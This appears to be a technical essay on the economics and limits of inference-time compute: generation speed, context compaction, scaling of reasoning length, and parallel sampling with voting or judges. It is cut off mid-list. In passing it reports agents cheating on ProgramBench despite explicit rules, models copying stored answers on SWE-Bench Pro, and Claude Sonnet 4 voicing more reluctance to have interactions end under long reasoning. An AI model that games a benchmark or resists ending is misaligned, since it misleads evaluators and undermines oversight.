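A very long chain of thought takes a long time to generate, even for a customer who can afford it. At 100 tokens a second, about the speed of the best model in late 2026, a million tokens take 2.8 hours and 100 million take 11.6 days. Paying more shortens the wait only up to a point, because a model normally generates its tokens one after another.

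### Why tokens come one at a time

A model can read a long document quickly because all the tokens are there from the start and the chips can process them together. When it writes, the 500th token depends on the 499th, so it can't begin one until it has finished the other. Each new token takes a pass through the whole model, and for every pass the chip has to fetch the weights from its memory. That sets a lower bound:

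time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch each second. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights to generate one token takes at least 21 milliseconds, and a single H100 can generate at most 47 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds.

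Splitting the model across several chips helps, because each chip then reads only its own share of the weights. But the chips also have to combine their partial results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers, or 320 times per token, and this takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, gives a simple formula for the total. With T for the reading time on one chip and N for the number of chips, it is

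time per token = T ÷ N + 320 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1)

For Llama 3 70B, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 ms | 0 ms | 47 |
| 4 | 5.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 168 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 308 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 |
| 256 | 0.1 ms | 9.6 ms | 103 |

Sixteen chips are 6.5 times as fast as one, and 64 are slower than 16. In Erdil's fuller model, which uses more realistic delays, speed peaks at 152 tokens a second with 24 chips. Without the delays, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed by using eight times as many chips, at twice the cost per token each time.

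Larger models take longer to generate each token, but the time grows more slowly than model size. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively, so the time grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights.

Generation also slows down as a chain of thought grows, because for each new token the chips have to read the stored results of computation on all the earlier ones. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, Erdil estimates that these results take up 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. At a million tokens they would take up 360 gigabytes, more than the weights. Newer designs compress the stored results, and DeepSeek's V3 needs about a sixth as much memory per token.

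### Speed for one user or output for many

Since fetching the weights takes most of the time, a provider can save money by using each fetch for many users. In the single-chip example, the H100 could add a token to each of about 300 answers in the same 21 milliseconds before arithmetic became the bottleneck. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cut the cost of a million tokens from about $12 to about 4 cents.

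Actual savings are smaller because the chips must also read each user's earlier text, and serving more users at once means exchanging more data. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test with medical language models in which serving 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. The factor would have been six if the extra requests had added no cost.

Providers can therefore serve users faster in smaller groups, but at a higher cost. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and costs twice as much. A million output tokens would cost $80 instead of $40, and take a little over an hour instead of nearly three.

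Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it came twice as fast. That valuation seems plausible for someone watching the answer appear on a screen, but much too high for an agent that works overnight.

### How long users wait

Artificial Analysis also measures how long models take on the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* has these figures for five of the leading models at their highest effort settings:

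| Model | Index score | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.5 | 198 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 14.1 | 153 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 32.8 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 25.2 | 337 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 10.0 | 82 |

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates the minutes per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed, so they leave out time the model spends waiting for a program to run.

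Fable 5.2 is slow because it writes so much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts its speed at 103 tokens a second and its average time per task at 44.1 minutes, slightly longer than on the leaderboard. That works out to about 270,000 tokens per task. OpenAI's models finish sooner partly because they write less. Artificial Analysis found that they need the fewest output tokens at most levels of performance.

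Other models released in 2026 generated tokens more slowly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 53 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 62 for Fable 5.1. The next table shows how different speeds affect long chains of thought.

| Tokens in the chain | 100 per second | 250 per second | 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
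| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 million | 1.2 days | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 million | 11.6 days | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 billion | 116 days | 46 days | 11.6 days |

The o3 preview generated 57 million tokens per ARC-AGI puzzle at its expensive setting. Generating them in a single chain at 100 tokens a second would have taken 6.6 days. The model took less than 14 minutes per puzzle because OpenAI divided the tokens among 1,024 separate attempts.

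### Ways to write faster

Speculative decoding works because models can process existing text faster than they can generate new text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts or rejects each token by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would have been without the small model. At the first rejection, it substitutes its own token and discards the rest of the draft.

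If the large model accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, each round produces on average

(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

With a at 0.8 and k at 4, a round produces 2.95 tokens on average. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the round takes as long as 1.4 ordinary passes, so text is generated about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, his model predicts 66% more speed for Llama 3 70B at the same cost, and about twice the speed for the 405-billion-weight version. These gains are calculated rather than measured, but the fastest Nvidia-based service for Llama 3 70B was faster than his model predicts is possible without such a technique.

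Another approach is to use fewer weights per token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for each token.

Using only some experts for each token saves less reading when a provider serves many users together, because their tokens need different experts. Suppose each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random. The chips then read an eighth of the expert weights for one user, 66% for eight users and 99% for 32. The design still saves arithmetic, and providers can spread the experts over many chips with little extra communication. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek's V3 can generate at most 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer weights but uses all of them for every token.

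Diffusion models start with a rough version of a stretch of text and refine many tokens together over several passes, instead of writing one token at a time. In June 2026, Inception's Mercury 2 generated 1,075 tokens a second, three times as many as the next fastest of 87 models, according to MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026). Diffusion may not explain the whole gap, because Mercury 2 also differs in other ways from the runner-up, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Diffusion may also help less with long reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

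Specialized hardware can also speed up generation. Groq's chips have up to 80 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips. That is about what his simple formula predicts, because speed grows only with the cube root of bandwidth when a provider uses the best number of chips, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner puts the advantage of Groq and Cerebras chips at five to ten times, but that compares them with an H100 rather than with the fastest Nvidia-based service. Groq and Cerebras chips also cost more to use.

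Ordinary chips have improved slowly by this measure. Erdil estimates that each of the three Nvidia generations up to the H100 raised speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, it would take ten generations before a chain of thought ten times as long could be produced in the same time. But the price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 4 to 10 a year, so time may become a tighter limit than money for the longest chains.

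Models can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations of office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75.

### Long attempts slow down RL training

Generation speed also limits how fast a developer can train a model with RL, because a program can't grade an attempt until the model has finished it. In the basic procedure, the developer waits for every attempt in a batch before updating the weights and starting the next batch. At 100 tokens a second, the longest attempt in each batch sets these limits:

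| Tokens in the longest attempt | Wait per update | Most updates in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | 25,900 |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2,590 |
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 259 |
| 10 million | 1.2 days | 26 |

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 3.3 years if each attempt were a million tokens long. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and nine months would allow about 2,400 of these updates. More chips don't shorten the time each update takes, but they allow more attempts per update, which raised the ceiling on performance in experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

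In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models with tasks that each last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." This underestimates the amount of information, since a developer can run thousands of attempts in the same month and learn from all of them. But the model could still apply what it had learned only once a month.

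The slowest attempts also waste computing time. AI Engineer, which runs developer conferences, describes a 2025 talk by a speaker named Garg about a Qwen model that wrote 32 answers to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the 1,280 answers were ready after 40 seconds and the rest took another 80, so the chips spent two thirds of the time waiting for about 13 answers.

Asynchronous training removes much of this idle time. One group of chips keeps generating attempts while another updates the model with the finished ones. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, one such method, PipelineRL, has become the usual choice in open-source RL training.

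Asynchronous training keeps the chips busy, but many attempts come from an older version of the model. If the weights change every five minutes, an attempt that takes 2.8 hours is 33 versions out of date when it ends. The AI company Applied Compute warns that learning from such stale attempts can make the model worse, and that the lag depends partly on how much longer the slowest answers are than the rest. Developers therefore limit how stale an attempt may be, and that limit becomes harder to meet as attempts get longer. The result of a very long attempt also still arrives late.

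### Which uses can wait

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records a delay of 214 seconds before the model began its answer, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models in the same price range. That setting is too slow for live conversation, such as a customer-service line, or for a bank that has to approve a card payment while the shopper waits at the till.

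A delay of a few hours is acceptable for work that people already hand over and collect later, such as reviewing a contract or fixing a bug overnight. It becomes a problem when the work needs several rounds of correction. Ten rounds of a million tokens each take 28 hours to generate, plus the time people need to read each draft and reply.

Letting a model think for days or weeks makes sense when the answer will still be useful and the rest of the project is slow. A company that expects to spend years testing a drug loses little by waiting 11.6 days for a better candidate molecule, and a mathematician who has been stuck on a proof for much longer can also wait. An answer that late would be useless for a weather forecast or for defending a network under attack.

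## How long one chain of thought stays useful

The leading models can take into account about a million tokens at once, which would take nearly three hours to write at current speeds. This limit, called the context window, also covers the question and any documents the model reads. Work that lasts for days therefore depends on what happens after the window fills. But on many tasks, extra thinking stops helping long before the window is full.

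### Memory and attention

A model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token. To write a new token, it compares other lists, called queries, with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the queries well.

Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 8 keys and 8 values per token in each of its 80 layers, and each holds 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token needs

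2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 kilobytes

Llama 3 70B would need 328 gigabytes of memory to hold a million tokens, which is more than four H100 chips have, and Mistral Large 2 would need 360 gigabytes. Meta built Llama 3 70B for much shorter texts.

The computation needed for each new token also grows with the length of the text. Each earlier token adds about 2.6 million operations, on top of the roughly 140 billion that the model's weights require at any length.

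| Tokens so far | Memory for earlier tokens | Attention arithmetic, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 gigabytes | 0.19 times |
| 100,000 | 33 gigabytes | 1.9 times |
| 1 million | 328 gigabytes | 19 times |

Generating a million-token chain of thought takes about 54 times as much arithmetic as generating a 100,000-token one. Compressed storage and sparse attention reduce the memory and arithmetic needed, and without such methods million-token windows would be hard to offer at current prices.

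### What fits in the window, and what the model uses

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of about a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026, and 400,000 for the slightly older GPT-5.3-Codex. Ord gives a million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's accuracy tends to fall as its context grows, even when the context still contains everything the model needs. Researchers call this context rot. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long contexts, cites losses of 13.9% to 85% that Du and colleagues reported in 2025. Newer models may do better, but developers of agents often start managing the context well before the window is full.

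### How compaction works

The usual solution is compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so that work can continue. Most coding agents do it in roughly this way:

1. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens in the context. When they reach a threshold, often 90–95% of the window, it interrupts the work.
2. It asks the model to summarise its progress, including any instructions from the user that still apply.
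3. It discards the old context and starts a new one with the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises again. As *RECAP* (2026) describes, it now works from the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

If a summary leaves something out, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent finds it again. Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt called for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The lost rules don't explain why agents cheated in these tests, because the cheating began before the first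 summary.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its own files what it is building, but those files rarely record instructions such as not to touch the database.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how compressing an agent's history affects its success rate. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

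| Point of compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding without any summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In coding, the files preserve most of the progress, so an agent with no memory of its earlier work still succeeded 58% to 72% of the time. In web search, the evidence exists only in the context, and later compaction loses more of it. Agents often repeated work that a summary had left out until they ran out of steps, and they tended to stop too soon when a summary presented a guess as a finding.

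These figures probably overstate the damage from ordinary compaction. The full coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, so a summary a tenth as long is very short. The agent also had only as many steps as the original run had left, so a slightly longer route counted as a failure even if the summary was good.

### Does the curve bend when compaction starts?

Most published curves of score against tokens stop before a modern context window is full. Ord guesses that compaction makes the curve bend at that point and continue with a slightly lower slope, so many millions of tokens of thinking would raise scores less than the earlier part of the curve suggests. He offered no data for this guess.

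Salle and colleagues came closest to testing this by varying the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long tasks, including ProgramBench and PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and about once or twice at the highest. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

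The two newer models' scores show no sign of a bend on this kind of work. The flat scores suggest that neither model did much worse with 380,000 tokens in context, unless the harm from longer contexts cancelled the benefit of fewer summaries. But the experiment covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each, and all of them let the agent save its progress in files.

A long proof or a search for evidence is more like the web-search tasks in *CompAct-Bench*, where Ord's guess looks more plausible. Salle and colleagues also cite tests by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, in which an agent using GPT-5 and compaction scored 70.5 on a search benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on nearly every line of a long input.

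The data from McFadyen and colleagues are less direct, because they used the same compaction threshold of 130,000 tokens throughout. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reaches that threshold after 65 steps. By then it has processed about 4.3 million tokens, because it rereads its context at every step. A budget of 10 million tokens would therefore include about two compactions, and a budget of 50 million about eleven. All ten models tested on short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so repeated compaction evidently didn't stop the gains, though they might have been larger without it.

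### When more thinking stops helping

Models can run out of useful ideas well before they reach the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted three essentially identical answers in a row. Even when the models were told that each answer was wrong, 86% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath and 99% of those on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way rather than at the token limit. On TerminalBench, 39% of unsolved runs reached the limit, so a higher one might have helped.

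Continuing to reason can also make a good answer worse. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a poorer one. McFadyen and colleagues found no such loss on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a working solution.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that several models became less accurate on some tasks as their reasoning got longer. The researchers first tried standard arithmetic benchmarks, where models stayed accurate. They then built five tasks, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details and logic puzzles with many constraints. They counted a change as a trend only if accuracy moved by more than 2% and the ranges of uncertainty didn't overlap. Because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke failures, the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

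The same project also tested safety-related behaviour. Anthropic reports that most models gave stable answers at all reasoning lengths, but that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more about not wanting its interactions to end when it reasoned for longer. A safety test with short reasoning could miss such a change.

Some 2026 models still do worse with more thinking. *CaveBench* (2026) compares low and high reasoning effort on 200 questions about physical apparatus shown in images. With high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is unlikely to be due to chance. Sol also did worse on some types of apparatus. On one type it fell from 70% to 50%, but each type has only ten questions, so the difference is two answers.

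Other apparent declines are probably noise. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models at several effort levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. In the paper's smaller set of repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

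The evidence that extra reasoning is wasteful is clearer than the evidence that it is harmful. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort also came from finding published answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the correct fix, which the model read on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%. A researcher who used the original scores to measure the inference boost would have counted some of this copying as better reasoning.

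### Thinking beyond the lengths used in training

Some models keep improving with more thinking, while others level off. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) relates this difference to how much compute the model used per task during training. He considers only methods that a model learns in training, such as writing a long chain of thought, not ones that users add afterwards, such as taking a vote among several answers.

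Suppose a model's RL training included chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. At inference, its performance might rise with length only up to 100,000 tokens, or it might keep rising at a million tokens or more, longer than any chain it was trained on. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

Tillman sets the limit at N, the per-task compute at or below which 99% of the training compute was spent. He doesn't use the longest attempt because a few unusually long training attempts shouldn't change which kind a model has. Suppose a training run has a million tasks of 10,000 tokens each and 100 tasks of a million tokens each, with equal compute per token. The long tasks use just under 1% of the total, so N is 10,000 tokens. With 200 long tasks, they would use about 2%, and N would be a million tokens.

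Tillman describes extrapolation by two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If gains continue up to 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with what the earlier curve predicts:

actual score at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve fitted to results below N. If a model scores 50% at N and 60% at ten times N, where the curve predicts 70%, then p is 0.5. Ord conjectures that with compaction, returns fall in a similar way, but at the edge of the context window instead of at N.

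Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and R1 had only the limited kind of scaling. DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero are consistent with this, since accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of training attempts. But there may have been a similar jump just because some attempts needed more room to finish.

He believes that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. The FrontierMath results from McFadyen and colleagues fit that timing. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those released from November 2025 onwards generally kept improving with larger budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, although gains eventually levelled off for models from every period.

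Neither result proves that newer models extrapolate, because developers may have trained them on longer tasks, which would raise both N and the useful budget. Outsiders don't know N for any leading model. The FrontierMath sample was also small, and some of the gain may come from extra guesses. Tillman acknowledges that people outside the companies mostly can't see the distinction, though he thinks the companies are probably measuring it.

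He expects the ceiling and the slope to improve as models get better at managing their context and agents learn to work together. Ceilings should be higher in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. He guesses that in many cases the ceiling will be at least 1,000 times N, or there will be no ceiling. The repeated answers on FrontierMath suggest that the models of early 2026 were still far from that, even when someone told them they were wrong.

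Compaction could be one route to extrapolation, because a model that has learned to continue from its own summary might be able to do so many more times than it did in training. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that training a model both to do the work and to write the summaries made it more accurate on tasks that needed compaction. But learning to summarise this way is difficult, because the reward comes only at the end of the task and depends on everything the model did after each summary.

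### Who pays for longer thinking

The distinction affects how we should divide the gains between RL and inference. If thinking helps only up to the lengths used in training, a developer has to pay for longer RL attempts before customers can buy longer answers. Suppose RL with attempts of 10,000 tokens costs $10 million, and the developer always needs the same number of attempts. Ignoring the rising cost of attention, and charging customers $40 per million tokens, gives these figures:

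| Useful length | RL cost if the model must train at that length | RL cost with compute extrapolation | Price of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $10 million | $10 million | $0.40 |
| 100,000 tokens | $100 million | $10 million | $4 |
| 1 million tokens | $1 billion | $10 million | $40 |

Training compute could increase more steeply in practice. When Khatri and colleagues roughly doubled the length limit, their model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling.

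Without extrapolation, part of what Ord counts as the inference boost therefore has a training cost too, because the extra tokens customers pay for are useful only if the developer has paid for RL at that length. If models do extrapolate, the same training can support much longer thinking, and a larger share of the gain comes from spending more per query.

Extrapolation would also weaken one of Ord's reasons for expecting a slowdown, that RL has become too expensive to keep scaling. A developer could keep improving its best results by having an already trained model think for longer, but would then depend even more on the recurring costs that Ord worries about.

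Tillman argues that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. An evaluator who knew that a model stopped improving at N could test it at N and be fairly confident of having seen its best performance. If the model instead keeps improving past N, someone willing to spend 100 times as much as the evaluator may get results that no test revealed.

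## Sampling many answers in parallel and choosing among them

A customer can have the model attempt a problem 100 times and keep one of the answers, which costs 100 times as much as a single attempt but doesn't require a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's o3 preview got its best ARC-AGI score this way, with 1,024 attempts per puzzle. In the simplest version, the model makes each attempt without seeing the others.

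### How the chance of success grows

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this gives 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, these values follow a steep S-curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes only about 22 times as many attempts, and the factor is nearly the same for any small p.

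Curves for whole benchmarks are much shallower because the problems differ in difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have five equal groups of problems, with the model solving problems in the first group once in 10 attempts, and those in the others once in 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts.

| Attempts | One problem with p = 1% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
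| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points, because it makes roughly one more group likely to be solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On individual mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over 128 problems improved only as a power law. They proved that such a power law requires enough problems with success rates close to zero.

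The formula applies to each problem, not to a benchmark's average score. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% no matter how many attempts it makes.

The mathematics data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the study Ord used as his example of brute force. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of software bugs with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, a small Llama model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and to 98.4% with 10,000. But without an answer key, the accuracy of the best method for choosing among its answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

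### Recognising the correct answer

The final score is a product:

score = chance that some attempt is correct × chance of choosing a correct one when there is one

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model produces a correct answer and how often it chooses one. One Qwen model made three attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems. It produced at least one correct answer for 38 problems but chose a correct answer for only 30, one fewer than the 31 it had solved with a single attempt.

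*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using eight answers to each problem on the 2025 AIME. Two Qwen models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, generated the answers.

| Method | Answers from the 1.7B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.7% | 69.3% |
| Learned judge picks the best | 40.4% | 69.6% |
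| Majority vote | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Untrained model combines all eight | 44.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained model combines all eight | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| At least one of the eight is correct | 61.4% | 83.5% |

In a majority vote, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt, groups matching answers and returns the most common one. Voting added about 10 points for both models without further model calls. Extra attempts stop helping once there are enough to identify the model's most common answer reliably, which took about 100 attempts in Brown and colleagues' tests.

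If the most common answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, 40% make the same mistake and the rest are scattered. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. If no wrong answer came up in more than 5% of attempts, the correct one would win nearly every time. At success rates below 50%, voting therefore amplifies errors only if enough of the wrong answers agree, although *DIANOIA* (2026) warns that it always does. Voting also works badly for computer programs, because correct programs can be written differently, which splits the vote.

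A learned judge is a model that reads and scores the attempts, and the attempt with the highest score becomes the answer. In the table, the judge has 72 billion weights but does worse than a simple vote, though it beat voting by 18.6% to 15.4% when the 1.7B model answered without thinking. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a model trained to judge its own programs. With eight attempts per problem, the model scored about 43% when it judged each program once and 48% when it judged each eight times. A perfect judge would have scored 54%.

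The judge's mistakes limit what more attempts can achieve. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the judge accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so about 17% of accepted answers are right, and taking more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

Judging also costs money. Yang and colleagues compared a judge with a vote on 292 sets of three mathematics answers. The judge gave 186 correct results and the vote gave 182, a difference that chance could explain. Leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12–21%.

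### Checking answers and combining them

For some tasks, a conventional program can check the candidate answers and return one that passes. It can run code against test cases or send proofs to a proof checker such as Lean. Yang and colleagues asked each of five inexpensive models to write three programs for each of 100 problems, which gave 500 sets of three.

| How the program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
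|---|---|
| Single attempt | 419 |
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first available program if it made no usable choice | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
| At least one of the three correct | 457 |

Each problem came with examples, and a larger set of hidden tests decided whether a program was correct. Choosing programs by the examples came within four problems of the maximum score, so any large further gain would have to come from more or better attempts. With a reliable proof checker, the score follows pass@n, and improvement stops when the only problems left are ones the model almost never solves. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in their bug-fixing benchmark had tests that gave inconsistent results, and that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected some correct solutions.

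The other option is to give all the attempts to a model and ask it to write a new answer. The model can correct mistakes or combine good steps from different attempts, which voting and judging can't do. Zhao and colleagues used RL to train a small model to do this, and the table above shows the results. Its lead over voting was largest when the attempts disagreed.

Combining attempts works less well when most are wrong. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.7% on the 2025 AIME by itself, but only 32.9% after reading eight wrong attempts. When up to three of the eight were correct, it scored 61.7%.

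Wu and colleagues proposed briefly training a small add-on to the model's weights on the eight attempts, then asking the question again without showing the model those attempts. Across ten benchmarks, this scored 10 points higher than solving the problem from scratch when up to three attempts were correct, but 4.5 points lower when all eight were wrong.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that repeats the combining step. The model keeps a pool of answers, combines random subsets into new answers, and repeats the process with those. The paper reports that ordinary RL can make a model perform worse with this method than its base model, because the training doesn't prepare it to combine answers. Part of an RL gain measured with single attempts may therefore disappear when a customer uses the model this way.

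### One long effort or many short ones

Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared serial revision with parallel sampling at equal token counts on 456 hard programming problems. The model either wrote a program, then judged and revised it for up to 16 rounds, or wrote up to 16 separate programs and chose one. With a single program, which took 60,000 tokens, it scored about 34%. At 160,000 tokens, it scored about 49% by revising and about 45% by choosing among separate programs. The score from revising levelled off near 55% at 500,000 tokens. Running 16 revision threads in parallel raised it to 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem.

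The serial version did better because each revision could use the criticism of the previous program. But this model had been trained with RL for that procedure, and models without such training often get stuck. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four steps on a group of similar answers that it then rarely left. Alternating between two models let the serial methods find correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than parallel sampling with the same compute.

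These experiments divide serial work into rounds, so they don't test a single unbroken chain of thought. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that did test one, in which a chain beyond a certain length did worse than parallel attempts with the same budget. I think serial work uses tokens better while the model is still finding and fixing errors, and fresh attempts are better once it starts repeating itself.

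The same number of tokens can also require different amounts of computation. Ten separate chains of 100,000 tokens need less than a fifth of the arithmetic of a single chain of a million tokens, based on the earlier figures for Llama 3 70B.

### Models that branch and merge their own reasoning

Some researchers train a model to decide for itself which parts of a problem to work on in parallel. In Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, the process has three steps:

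1. The model reasons normally until it finds parts that don't depend on one another, then lists them.
2. A program starts a separate thread for each part, and the threads run at the same time without seeing each other.
3. The program joins the results into one text, and the model continues from there.

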